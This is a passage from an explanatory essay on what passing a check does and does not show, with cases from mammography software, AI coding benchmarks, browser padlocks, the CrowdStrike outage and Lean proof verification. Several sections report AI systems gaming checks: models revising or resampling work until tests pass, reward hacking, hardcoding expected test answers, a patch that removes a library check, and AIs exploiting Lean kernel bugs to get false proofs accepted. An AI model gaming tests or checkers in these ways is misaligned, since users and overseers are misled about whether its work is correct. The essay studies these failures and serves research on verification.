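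Povyakalo and colleagues found signs of this in the British mammography trial, which had reported no significant average effect. Using decisions made without the software, they rated each cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it, and each reader's skill as the share of cancers correctly recalled minus the share of healthy patients wrongly recalled. They then estimated how the software changed the chance of a correct decision for each combination of skill and difficulty.

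The software raised the share of correct decisions by 1.6 percentage points for the 44 less skilled readers on the 45 easier cancers, but lowered it by 14.5 points for the six most skilled readers on the 15 harder cancers. Those six had recalled 40 per cent of the harder cancers without the software, compared with 29 per cent for the others. With it, they fell to about 26 per cent and lost their advantage, much as the stronger writers did when Word's language checker was on.

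The small gain applied to nearly 2,000 decisions, which amounts to roughly 32 more cancers recalled. The large loss applied to only 89 decisions, or roughly 13 fewer cancers recalled. Neither effect is visible in an average over the whole trial. A clinic with unusually skilled readers or difficult cases might therefore see a clear loss from software that seemed harmless in the trial.

The evidence for the loss is suggestive at best, because it rests on six readers and the researchers chose the dividing lines between groups after looking at the results. Some of the six may also have ranked highest partly through luck, and would then tend to do worse the next time with or without the software. Povyakalo and colleagues consider this unlikely because a reader's skill score was not significantly related to the share of cancers they found. That test came close to significance, though, so luck may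 account for part of the drop. The researchers also found no significant effect when they looked separately at the cancers the software had marked correctly and those it had not, so it is unclear whether missing marks caused the loss.

### Work produced to pass the check

A checker's catch rate also depends on how the producer responds to its verdicts. In the example of 1,000 pieces of work, suppose the AI model sees the checker's reports and revises everything that failed until it passes. The user then sees 1,000 green ticks, however the model made the revisions. If the model repairs all 270 faulty pieces that the checker caught, 30 errors remain, and 3 per cent of the passed pieces contain one. If it repairs half of them and changes the rest only enough to pass, the figure is 16.5 per cent. If it repairs none, 30 per cent of the passed pieces contain an error, the same rate as before anyone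 ran the checker.

A model can also throw away failed work and start again until something passes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested this on short programming problems. They used each problem's original tests as the checker and a much larger set of tests to identify false passes. Retrying produced more passes but could not make a pass more trustworthy. Problems that needed many attempts tended to be hard, and their eventual passes were more likely to be false. Weaker models produced more false passes than stronger ones, and some could not match a single attempt by a strong model however often they retried. The models are now old, but the argument applies to any checker that sometimes passes faulty work.

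Training can have a similar effect. Developers often reward a model when its code passes a set of tests. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the developers of the Qwen language models, argues that this widens the gap between what the tests check and what people want, because the model learns to exploit the difference as well as to solve the task. The team treats this as a special case of a false pass, in which the model has found a way around the tests instead of passing through a gap by accident. After the team filtered out training tasks with poor tests and began monitoring how the model reached its solutions, the share of tasks passed through shortcuts fell from 29 per cent to under 1 per cent.

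How much confidence a pass deserves also depends on the instructions the model was given. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered tests to contradict the written task, so that every pass was a false one. On one set of short problems, changing the instructions cut GPT-5's pass rate from 92 per cent to 1 per cent. Leaving out the request to pass all the tests was not enough. The strictest wording told the model to stop and explain if a test was wrong. On larger tasks, strict wording lowered the rate only to 54 per cent, from 66 per cent under looser instructions.

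Few real test suites contradict their own specification, so these rates are weak evidence about everyday work. In *EvilGenie* (2025), which used ordinary programming problems, three commercial coding agents wrote the expected test answers directly into their code in at most 2.1 per cent of 145 clearly worded problems. The rates were 22 to 44 per cent on ambiguous problems, but there were only nine of those.

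Models can produce many false passes without any such trick. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a data-reading tool to an entire operating system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately. The researchers withheld other tests that combined the same features, as real users would, without requiring anything beyond the specification.

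Every model passed nearly all of the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests differed. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones. Stronger models had smaller gaps, though every model had one. Newer models have since replaced those in the study. Larger programs tended to have larger gaps. Among the worst tenth of results, the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

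Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", a term for satisfying a measure without achieving its purpose, but they found few deliberate exploits. More often, the agents had built features that worked individually but failed when combined. In both cases, a user who relies on the visible tests gets a false pass.

Adding tests that combined features did not reliably help. It cut the gap for a database program from 35 points to 9, but widened it for a compiler by 25 points. On several other tasks it made almost no difference, perhaps because the agents could not get the features to work together even when the tests showed them what was wrong.

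## Reading more into a pass than was checked

The agents' programs had passed their visible tests, and anyone who reran those tests would probably have got the same result. A user goes wrong only by concluding that the whole program works. People can read too much into an accurate pass in three ways: they can mistake the checked property for a different one, assume that results on the tested inputs hold for all inputs, or forget the assumptions behind the check. A remedy for one of these mistakes may not fix another. For example, a larger test suite covers more inputs but does not help someone who has misunderstood what the tests measure.

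### The wrong property: the browser padlock

In the 1990s, web browsers began to show a padlock when a page loaded over HTTPS, the protocol that encrypts traffic between a browser and a website. The site needs a certificate, which its owner can get cheaply by proving control of the web address. The padlock therefore shows that the connection to whoever controls that address is encrypted, but not that the owner is honest. Nearly all phishing sites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords, use HTTPS and so qualify for the padlock, according to the Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023).

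Many people think the padlock means more than a secure connection. For *It builds trust with the customers*, von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark (2022) asked 1,880 American users of Google's Chrome browser what the icon meant and let them choose several answers. Just 11 per cent chose only the secure connection, 59 per cent chose it along with other meanings, and 30 per cent did not choose it.

The last two groups together make up the 89 per cent who the researchers said had misconceptions. That count is strict, because it includes people who ticked both "the connection to the website is secure" and the vaguer "the website is secure", and some of them may have meant the same thing by both. A plainer mistake, made by 51 per cent, was to think that the padlock made it safe to enter data on the site.

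Earlier in the survey, the same people had judged a picture of an unfamiliar online shop. The researchers chose at random whether the address bar showed a padlock, a neutral settings icon or nothing. With the padlock, 74 per cent said they would probably continue with their order, compared with 50 per cent with no icon. Yet only 44 per cent of those who saw the padlock mentioned it when explaining their judgement. Most people talked about the look and content of the shop. Among those who did mention the padlock, 88 per cent of those who misunderstood it found the shop trustworthy, compared with 75 per cent of those who understood it.

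These were stated intentions about an imaginary purchase, and the survey had just prompted people to think about security. Real behaviour may depend much less on such signs. Chrome used to display a company's legal name beside the address if the company had passed a more thorough identity check. In *The Web's Identity Crisis*, Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019) analysed an experiment that hid the name from 1 per cent of users. Most measures of behaviour, including how often people submitted forms, did not change. But those users still saw the padlock, so the experiment does not show that people ignore it. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues also cite a study in which more people entered passwords on phishing sites or clicked phishing links when the browser showed signs of HTTPS.

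Chrome's developers redesigned the padlock in 2016 after finding that many users misunderstood it, but the misunderstanding persisted. In May 2023 they announced that a settings icon would replace it that September, partly because the new icon does not suggest that a site is trustworthy. By then the padlock was also less useful for telling sites apart, because more than 95 per cent of page loads in Chrome on Windows used HTTPS. Chrome would still warn users about unencrypted connections.

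### The untested input: a median that is sometimes wrong

Software developers often measure *line coverage*, the share of a program's lines that run during the tests. The following Python function is supposed to find the median of a list of numbers:

```python
def median(numbers):
    ordered = sorted(numbers)
    middle = len(ordered) // 2
    answer = ordered[middle]
    return answer
```

Suppose a function that computes medians has two tests. One checks that the median of 7, 1 and 4 is 4, and the other checks that the median of 5 alone is 5. Both pass and every line runs, so line coverage is 100 per cent. But the median of an even number of values is halfway between the two middle ones, so for 20, 30, 50 and 90 it is 40, and the function returns 50. The tests did not reveal this error because neither used a list of even length.

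Running the function on such a list might not expose the mistake. A test that only checks that the function returns a number would run all five lines on 20, 30, 50 and 90, and pass. As Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, coverage shows which lines a test reached. The test's *assertions*, the statements that compare results with expected ones, determine whether it can detect a wrong answer. An assertion may also be wrong. If a programmer or an AI model runs the function, sees 50 and copies that into a test as the expected answer, the test will pass until someone fixes the fault, and then fail.

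AI-written tests can also miss the requirements that the AI-written code misses. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment with two models that are now old, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Among code changes that passed AI-generated tests, 22 per cent of Claude's and 33 per cent of GPT-4o's failed a benchmark's own tests. When the system revised its code using the generated tests, more changes passed them, but the share of those that failed the benchmark's tests rose to 25.5 per cent for Claude and 35.9 per cent for GPT-4o.

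### Code that passes tests and fails review

The benchmark tests are incomplete. SWE-bench Verified, the set of tasks from which METR took its AI-written changes, contains 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. An AI system writes a *patch*, a change to the code, and the benchmark runs only the test files that human developers changed when they fixed the same problem, so it may not detect damage elsewhere in the program.

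Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined patches from three AI systems that had passed the benchmark's tests. When they ran all of each project's tests, 7.8 per cent of the patches failed. They then used a language model to write tests to expose differences in behaviour between the AI's patch and the human fix, and found differences for 29.6 per cent of the patches.

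One of these patches was for SymPy, a Python library for algebra. With a certain setting switched off, trying to create a point with the coordinates 1 and 2 produced an error stating that imaginary coordinates were not allowed. The human developers corrected the way the library recognised imaginary numbers. The AI system made the library skip the check for imaginary coordinates whenever the setting was off. This removed the false error and passed the benchmark's tests, but the library then accepted points that did have imaginary coordinates.

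A patch that behaves differently from the human fix can still be correct, because a problem can have several good solutions. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the patches that behaved differently and judged 22 wrong, four right and 51 uncertain. They combined the definite errors with the failures on the full test suites and estimated that about 11 per cent of all passing patches were wrong. The true figure could be higher, because some of the uncertain patches may also be wrong.

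In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) found that 18.6 per cent of the patches that pass the benchmark's original tests fail the strengthened tests from the SWE-ABS project.

| Second check on patches that had passed | Share it rejected |
|---|---|
| All of the project's own tests (Wang and colleagues) | 7.8% |
| All of those tests plus inspection of a sample (Wang and colleagues) | About 11%, estimated |
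| Strengthened tests (counted by Shen and colleagues) | 18.6% |
| Maintainers deciding whether to accept the patch (METR) | Roughly half, adjusted for their strictness |

The figures are not strictly comparable, because the studies used different patches and measured different things. The first three rows are about whether the code behaves correctly, which the original tests checked on too few inputs. METR's maintainers also rejected code that was badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Someone who reads a pass as "ready to merge" is therefore assuming qualities that the tests don't check, and better tests of the code's behaviour would not correct that mistake. Objections to minor flaws do not seem to explain the whole gap. When METR counted a patch as successful if a maintainer thought it was more than 80 per cent of the way to being acceptable, the AI systems' scores were still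 about half of what the tests had suggested.

Expert judgement is not a perfect standard either. In an older study that Wu and colleagues describe, 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five judging each patch, and all five agreed on only 118. Maintainers can also accept code without establishing that it does its job. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes that AI agents wrote to make software faster. Only one in nine included a test of speed. Of 30 that maintainers had merged, nine produced no significant gain or made the software slower on its main task, and nearly half changed the program's behaviour on inputs that the tests didn't cover. Most of the merged tests would also have passed on the old code, so passing them was no evidence of an improvement.

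A team might add an AI reviewer as a further check. Shen and colleagues gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 patches that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests, 55 of which they classed as wrong. The models could read the project's code and run their own tests. A model accepted 45 per cent of the wrong patches at the best setting and 78 per cent at the worst. Two of the three authors work for a company whose product uses AI reviewers, so they had no obvious reason to make such reviewers look bad. However, the "wrong" label is debatable for 32 of the 55 patches, because the original problem report may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked for.

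A failure can mislead for the same reason. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after estimating that about 30 per cent of its tasks were broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes faults including tests so incomplete that unfinished work can pass, and tests so strict that they reject working solutions over details nobody had asked for. Human reviewers chose incomplete tests as the most common issue for 9.4 per cent of the tasks.

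### Scientists who run the code

Many researchers who use AI to write code have no test suite. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 accounts in which researchers, most of them at American universities, described one occasion when they had used AI for programming. Just over half described running the code. Others inspected the output, read the code or looked at a graph. Only 3 per cent mentioned automated tests, and 2 per cent a review by another person.

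When running the code is the only check, code passes if it produces no error message. The faulty median function would pass on any non-empty list of numbers. A scientist who expected a median near 40 might notice that 50 was too high, but scientists often write programs because they don't know the answer.

The researchers' confidence in their checking was not reliably related to the methods they reported. It was more closely related to their confidence in the AI tool and in their ability to do the task alone. These accounts may understate how much the researchers checked, because they described a single occasion from memory, and O'Brien and colleagues counted only methods that participants explicitly mentioned. For example, they counted "I tested it" as running the code, not as using automated tests.

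### The forgotten assumption: CrowdStrike's 21st field

On 19 July 2024, a software update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows devices around the world, millions of them according to The Hacker News (2024). The file responsible had passed an automated validator, and CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how.

CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs partly in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can bring down the whole computer. The company regularly updates it with files of rules for recognising attacks. In February 2024, CrowdStrike introduced a new type of rule. Its written definition listed 21 input fields, but the code on customers' computers supplied only 20 values.

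At first the mismatch did no harm, because every rule had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the software did not need to look up the missing value. One of the rules sent out on 19 July required a specific match in that field. The validator passed the file because the definition it checked against listed 21 fields. On customers' computers, the software tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of the list, and crashed Windows.

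The file matched the definition, but the pass was misleading because it relied on an unchecked assumption that the definition correctly described the software on customers' computers. Nobody could have found the mismatch between the definition and the software by comparing the file with the definition.

The earlier evidence had the same gap. All the rules in CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases had a wildcard in the 21st field. The new type of rule also passed a stress test, which used a rule designed to match any value. The first several files of such rules then worked on customers' computers. A manager who counted these successes might have thought that several independent checks supported the release. But none of them had required the software to read the 21st value, so the false assumption went undiscovered.

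CrowdStrike puts each new version of its Falcon software through Microsoft's certification programme, which tests it with the newest rule files available at the time. Rule files that CrowdStrike sends out later do not go through certification, because they count as configuration data, not a new version. The certificate therefore covered a combination of software and rules that was no longer in use on the day of the crash.

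The company's report does not record what its engineers believed when they saw the validator's pass, so it is better evidence of how overreliance on a pass can be built into a release process than of how individuals read too much into one. CrowdStrike has since corrected the number of fields, changed both the validator and the software to check for the mismatch, and begun releasing rule files in stages.

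The software that runs the tests can also contain faulty assumptions. Wu and colleagues describe an early set of experiments on automatic program repair in which the program under repair was a PHP interpreter, and the repaired version was used to help judge its own tests. In a more recent audit, correcting the program that reads SWE-bench's test logs changed the verdict on 79 patches in the Verified set.

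### From "not flagged" to "verified"

When a checker hasn't flagged something, people may also infer that it was checked. Psychologists have studied this inference using news headlines. Fact-checkers can examine only a small part of what people post online, so a headline may lack a warning because they found it accurate or because they never looked at it.

Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, attached warnings to some false headlines and left others unmarked. The warnings made people less likely to believe the marked headlines. But people who saw the warnings rated the unmarked false headlines as more accurate than a comparison group that saw no warnings did. A second experiment found a similar effect on which headlines people would consider sharing. The effect disappeared when the researchers also labelled some true headlines as verified, because a missing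 label then suggested that nobody had checked the headline.

It can be reasonable to believe unmarked headlines slightly more, because once fact-checkers have marked some false headlines, the rest are on average a little more likely to be true. The mistake is to trust them more than the fact-checkers' coverage justifies. Software that marks failures and leaves everything else blank can lead people to make the same mistake. In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, for instance, the screen looked the same whether the system had cleared a medicine or had no rule for it.

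The headline experiments involved short claims that people judged at a glance, and the effect may be smaller or larger for code or prescriptions. People also don't always notice that a warning is missing. In the padlock survey, only 6 per cent mentioned the absence of a warning as a reason to trust the shop. Chrome's newer design relies on warnings to mark the exceptions, so an unmarked page still implies an encrypted connection, but most users probably won't draw any conclusion, right or wrong, from the absence of a warning.

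### Would people understand the coverage if they saw it?

Stating what a pass covers does not always stop people from reading more into it. When a Chrome user clicks the icon beside the address, a panel opens that says the "connection is secure". The message is accurate, and it is only about the connection, but von Zezschwitz and colleagues found that seeing the panel made people more comfortable about buying from a shop they did not know, whichever icon they had seen before. Some of this reassurance was reasonable, because people who had seen no padlock may have worried that the connection was unencrypted.

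The most precise way to state a checked property is a formal specification, written in logic so that software can test it. Researchers often claim that people can read such specifications and use them to judge whether a system will behave as they want. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, reviewed 25 papers that made this claim and found that none had tested it on anyone but the papers' own authors.

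They then ran their own experiment with 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, the use of logic to specify and verify systems. Each participant saw 30 situations from a simple game of capture the flag, in which a blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home without running into red players. Each situation came with a set of rules for the blue team's movements. Participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, whether some would lose, or whether no plan could obey them.

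On average, participants were right 45 per cent of the time. Half of the rule sets were valid, so a person who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50 per cent. Participants usually answered "valid", even for rules that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. If so, they made the same mistake as a developer who sees the median function work on three numbers and assumes it works on any list.

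Unfamiliar symbols do not explain the result. The rules appeared as formulas, English text or decision trees. Participants preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to accuracy. Familiarity with formal methods helped somewhat, but the participants who had it were very confident in their answers, and no less confident when they were wrong.

The experiment was a hard test. Most participants had just learned the notation, the task was new to all of them, and a wrong answer cost them at most a small payment. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) studied people trained in a similar logic. They did better on the easier question of whether one particular sequence of events obeyed a formula, but even they had a number of common misconceptions. Siu and colleagues also cite a study of students on a specification course who understood 89 per cent of the symbols in a formal language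 but only 63 per cent of the examples in which an operation was incomplete. Noticing what a specification leaves out may therefore be harder than reading what it contains, a particular problem for anyone judging coverage. The same difficulty can let a mistranslated theorem through a proof assistant.

Most statements of coverage could be much simpler than these rules. For example, a note on the payment service could say that the tests simulate one failed call followed by a successful one. Any developer would understand that, but they would still have to think of the late confirmation themselves, because the note would not mention it.

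## Machine-checked proofs: what the check mark guarantees

A proof can close the gap that let the faulty median function pass its tests, because it covers lists of any length. Lean's manual also explains in some detail what its check marks depend on, so users can learn what they still have to check themselves, even with a very strong checker.

### How Lean checks a proof

Every theorem in Lean has a statement and a proof, as in this one-line example:

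```lean
theorem small : 2 + 2 ≠ 5 := by decide
```

The statement is between the first colon and the `:=`, and the proof comes after the `:=`. This proof is a single *tactic*, a command that tells Lean how to look for a proof. This one, `decide`, checks the statement by calculation. Longer proofs combine many tactics with earlier results, often from a shared library called Mathlib, which contains nearly 300,000 theorems according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

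Lean turns the tactics into a *proof term*, an expression that spells out every step, and passes it to the kernel. Lean's logic is a type theory, so every expression has a type. A statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. The kernel therefore checks a proof much as a compiler checks that a function expecting a number does not receive text. Mistakes in the software that builds the proof term, or in the tactics that a person or an AI wrote, cannot produce a false theorem as long as the kernel rejects every bad term.

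None of this protects against a mistranslated theorem.

### A false version of Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem says that when n is at least 3, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a plausible attempt to state it, equivalent to this one:

```lean
def FermatsLastTheorem : Prop :=
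  ∀ n a b c : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The symbol ∀ means "for all", ℕ stands for the natural numbers, and the arrow means "implies". The code means that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ differs from cⁿ. This is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

Lean compiles this code without an error because a statement only has to be well formed. Someone could waste time trying to prove the mistaken statement, but a sound kernel would reject any proof of it.

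A misstatement that makes the theorem easier is more dangerous. Suppose someone excludes zero but confuses "for all" with "there exist". The statement is then only that some positive whole numbers fail to satisfy Fermat's equation for some n of at least 3. The numbers 1, 1 and 1 prove it with n = 3, because 1³ + 1³ does not equal 1³. Lean would accept this proof even if the theorem were named `FermatsLastTheorem`.

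A proof can itself be evidence that a theorem was stated correctly, since a careless version of a hard theorem is often false and so has no proof. Xena applies this reasoning to the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all of them carefully, and thought the existence of a proof was by far the strongest evidence that the statement was correct. This reasoning offers little protection against an error that makes a theorem trivial.

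### The Lean files in OpenAI's October release

*Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) reports that OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers by its AI models in October 2026. The models spent an average of three hours on each result, and about 45 per cent of the papers came with Lean code. Readers who see a Lean file next to a paper might assume that Lean has verified the paper's main theorem.

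Xena reports that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, or 13 per cent, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4, a lesser result, though Xena calls it an impressive achievement.

OpenAI had said only that the code went with the papers, and according to Xena, it seems to have published before some of the formal versions were complete. As of mid-November, nobody had systematically compared the formal statements with the papers, though Xena gives no reason to expect mismatches.

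OpenAI later withdrew three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. This is only weak evidence that Lean made a difference, because 55 per cent of the papers had no Lean code, and three papers picked at random would all lack it about one time in six.

In December OpenAI posted six papers about the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the same smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers also claim that infinitely many counterexamples exist, but the accepted proof of a single case does not establish this.

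Statements can also be wrong on a large scale. In spring 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing 45,000 verified declarations (definitions, theorems and the like). *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) quotes Lean users who examined the results. The project had reported translating 56 per cent of the target statements in one of the books, but a user who looked through the translations could not find one without a fatal error. The project had checked whether its translations were faithful mainly by asking other AI models. The quoted comments come from a few readers and cover only parts of the library, so they don't establish an error rate for all 26 books.

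### Four levels of checking

A check mark can appear even next to a correctly stated theorem that nobody has proved. Lean's reference manual describes four increasingly strict checks and recommends choosing between them according to where the proof came from. It calls a proof attempt honest if the aim is a valid proof, even if the result contains mistakes, and calls code malicious if it goes out of its way to mislead the user or exploit a bug. The manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. This precaution is sensible even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone, because a model that keeps trying until something passes may find a bug in the checker before it finds a proof.

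According to the Lean manual, blue double check marks beside a theorem are enough for everyday work. They mean that the kernel has accepted a proof based on the definitions, theorems and axioms (statements Lean accepts without proof) in the file and everything it imports. The marks rule out an unfinished proof of that particular theorem, as well as errors caused by unintentional bugs in a tactic. But a theorem still gets its marks if it relies on an earlier result whose proof is just `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. The user therefore has to trust the people who wrote the imported libraries, and trust that nobody has added a false axiom.

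The second check, the command `#print axioms`, lists every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. Three standard axioms are harmless. A `sorry` anywhere in these dependencies appears as an additional axiom, as does any assumption an author has added. The user still has to trust the authors' honesty, because a Lean file can contain a program that runs while Lean builds the project and adds a theorem without sending it to the kernel.

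A tool called lean4checker catches the simpler forms of this trick. When Lean builds a project, it stores the finished proofs in files. The tool runs these stored proofs through the kernel again, which also exposes some bugs in how Lean keeps track of the kernel's results. According to the manual, users who rely on this check still have to believe that the proof's authors are not "very cunningly malicious". A determined attacker could corrupt the stored files, change how Lean interprets the notation in the statement, or take over the computer during the build.

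For the strictest check, the user writes the statement independently of whoever supplies the proof and puts it in a challenge file, with `sorry` in place of the proof. The other party then submits a solution. A tool called comparator builds the solution in a sandbox, an isolated environment that protects the rest of the computer. Outside the sandbox, it confirms that the statement and all its definitions match the challenge exactly, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it. In "paranoid" mode, which the manual recommends for anything possibly malicious, comparator runs several independently written kernels.

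Comparator still depends on its own code, the sandbox, the soundness of Lean's logic, and the kernels not sharing a bug. It also depends on the person who wrote the challenge stating the theorem correctly. If the challenge contains the version of Fermat's theorem that says "there exist", comparator will pass the trivial proof.

Someone also has to run the checks. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contains 13 million lines of AI-written Lean code, and the Xena post reports that its author ran out of memory trying to compile the proof. He told Anthropic that he could not make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

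### The kernel bug of July 2026

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean file, produced with AI assistance, that appeared to disprove the Collatz conjecture. According to the conjecture, if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Kumar's file contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's official kernel and a second kernel called nanoda accepted it. The proof was wrong, as *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains.

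The official kernel had skipped a check. Lean users can define new data types, which may have parameters. A list type, for example, has a parameter for the type of item it contains. When one type appeared inside the definition of another, the kernel created a simplified auxiliary type. This type left out any parameter that the inner type never used, so the kernel did not check the expression supplied for that parameter. An invalid expression there could lead to a proof of `False`, Lean's name for a contradiction, from which every statement follows. Lean's normal front end would have caught the expression, but a program inside a Lean file can send a definition straight to the kernel.

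Nanoda examined the part that the official kernel skipped, but the copy that accepted the proof was a week old and had an unrelated bug in a different check. The nanoda project had fixed that bug before anyone reported the Lean bug. The proof's error was in an expression that the official kernel never inspected and the old nanoda wrongly accepted.

Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. If it had, the two failures were not independent. Even if two checkers each miss very few bad proofs, they offer much less protection when the producer can search for a proof that both miss.

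On 28 July, three days after the false proof became public, Kiran Gopinathan traced it to the kernel and reported the bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour later and had released corrected versions by 1 August. De Moura adds that anyone who relies on a second kernel needs current versions of both kernels.

Lean's release notes (2026) describe another kernel bug from that month, fixed on 22 July. Patrick Hulin found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. It too let a malicious program make the kernel accept a false theorem, but only if the program ran in the same process as the kernel. Comparator runs the two in separate processes, so it was not affected.

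De Moura predicted that such cases will keep happening, because "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels" (quoted in an Openwall security notice, 2026). In his postmortem, he recommends using independent kernels and keeping them up to date.

Lawrence Paulson, who developed the proof assistant Isabelle, wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported several such cases. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda, an independent checker, caught all of them. This answers Paulson's specific point, but people had gone looking for these bugs, so it doesn't show how often a second kernel will stop a false proof that someone has published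 in good faith.

Paulson's deeper objection is that Lean's kernel does too much. Some other proof assistants start from a few basic axioms and derive their data types and recursive functions outside the kernel. This takes a lot of work, but a mistake in the code that does this cannot create a contradiction. The Collatz bug was in the part of Lean's kernel that handles complex data types, which supports his case. Paulson acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

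Lean's developers have kept the larger kernel but added ways to check its results. In October, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) announced four additional kernels. Anthropic's Claude models wrote one of them, con-leche, and proved it consistent under heavy human supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, so con-leche cannot accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one.

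The proof is itself a Lean proof that the official kernel checked, so a bug in that kernel could in principle undermine it. Con-leche could also go wrong if the compiler that turns it into a working program has a bug. To reduce that risk, the developers used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. The two programs use different compilers, which are very unlikely to share a bug. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site, runs many kernels on valid and invalid proofs and ranks the kernels first by how few invalid proofs they accept.

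These kernels work well on ordinary projects. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib, 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds. But de Moura says the current way of running external kernels does not scale to the largest projects, such as the 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and another of more than 50 million lines. A second kernel would be most useful for these proofs because they are too long for anyone to read.

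### A false proof that one command exposes

Trail of Bits' bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem also got blue check marks, but it did not exploit a kernel bug. Lean can speed up a calculation by running it as compiled machine code and accepting the result as an axiom. A proof that does this depends on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel.

Trail of Bits found that one of Lean's functions for extracting part of a text had a logical definition that didn't match its compiled code. If someone asked for one byte at an extremely distant position, the definition gave an empty text, but the compiled code gave the whole original text. Lean could therefore prove that the same result was both empty and not empty. Any statement follows from that contradiction, including both Fermat's Last Theorem and its negation.

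The second level of checking exposes the problem because `#print axioms` lists an extra axiom for the compiled calculation. The kernel had correctly checked that the theorem followed from its axioms, but one of the axioms was false. The extra axiom means that the trusted base is larger than usual. It does not by itself show that a proof is wrong, since legitimate proofs also use compiled calculations.

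About 90 minutes after Trail of Bits reported the problem, a Lean developer proposed a fix for the unsafe memory use that caused it, and the fix was in place about three hours after the report. The team removed the remaining mismatch between the definition and the compiled code five days after the report.

### Is Lean's logic reliable?

In both cases, software did not behave as its designers intended. A more basic problem would be a contradiction in the rules themselves, because a kernel that followed them perfectly could then accept a false theorem. All four levels of checking rest on the assumption that Lean's logic is sound.

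Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres and then led a project to verify the proof formally, offers reassurance on this point by citing a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner. Werner showed how to translate ordinary set theory into a type theory of the kind Lean uses. He also showed how to translate a version of that type theory back into set theory, if one adds the assumption that certain enormous infinite sets, called inaccessible cardinals, exist. A contradiction in that version of the type theory would then produce a contradiction in the extended set theory.

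*Reflections on Trusting Lean* (2026) makes the comparison more exact for statements in second-order arithmetic, a formal language for talking about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. It proves that Lean's type theory can prove such a statement exactly when set theory with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals can.

This is strong evidence for a mathematician who already trusts set theory, since Lean's logic requires only a modest further assumption. It does not prove that either system is free of contradictions or protect against a kernel that fails to follow the rules. De Moura classes the July bug as a kernel mistake of this kind.

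### A true theorem with an unchecked written proof

AI-written results now often come in two forms, a paper in English and a proof in Lean. Mathematicians call it *autoformalisation* when AI produces the Lean version from the paper. Bastounis and colleagues warn that a Lean proof passing the check does not show that the argument in the paper is correct.

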